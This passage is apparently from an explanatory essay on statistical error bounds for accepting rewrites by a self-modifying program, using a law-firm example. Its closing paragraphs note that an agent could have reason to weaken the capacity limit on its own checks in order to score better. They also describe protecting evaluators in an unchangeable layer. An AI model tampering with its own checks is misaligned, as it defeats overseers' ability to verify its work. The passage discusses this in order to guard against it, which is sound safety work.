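where *n* is the number of marked examples and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. Every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error by at least *τ*, except with a small probability. The firm can use the same examples again and again, provided it didn't use them to choose the limits.

This protection can require many examples or a large reduction in error. If the constant is 1, *K* is 10 and *δ* is 5%, a thousand examples give an *ε* of about 0.11, so a rewrite would have to reduce the measured error by at least 23 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, the minimum falls to about 2.3 points. The program can also accept only a limited number of rewrites. If the true error starts at 20%, the best model in the family has an error of 5%, and *τ* is 1 point, it can accept at most 15.

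If a program may write arbitrary code, limiting the code's length would also limit the program's capacity. But a 10-kilobyte routine contains 80,000 bits, so the simplest bound on capacity is 80,000. The firm would need far more than a thousand examples to get a useful guarantee from that bound.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks are able to memorise random labels, yet when trained on real data they often do well on new examples, because real data are much more regular than the worst case. The theorem also assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the marked ones. If clients gain the right to withdraw access to their files, that assumption fails, and a limit on capacity won't detect the change.

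Both checks must also be protected from the program they test. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent could have a reason to weaken the capacity limit, since a larger family of models may score better. They say the check must either stay fixed or be protected by another check, which would then need protection itself, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget in a layer that rewrites cannot change.

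In 2009, rwallace argued that every self-modifying system depends on some unchanging lower layer. These results do not prove that claim, but their guarantees do rely on such a layer. The law firm could keep its acceptance check on a separate computer that the search program cannot write to, but it would need an independent reason to trust any new version of the check.
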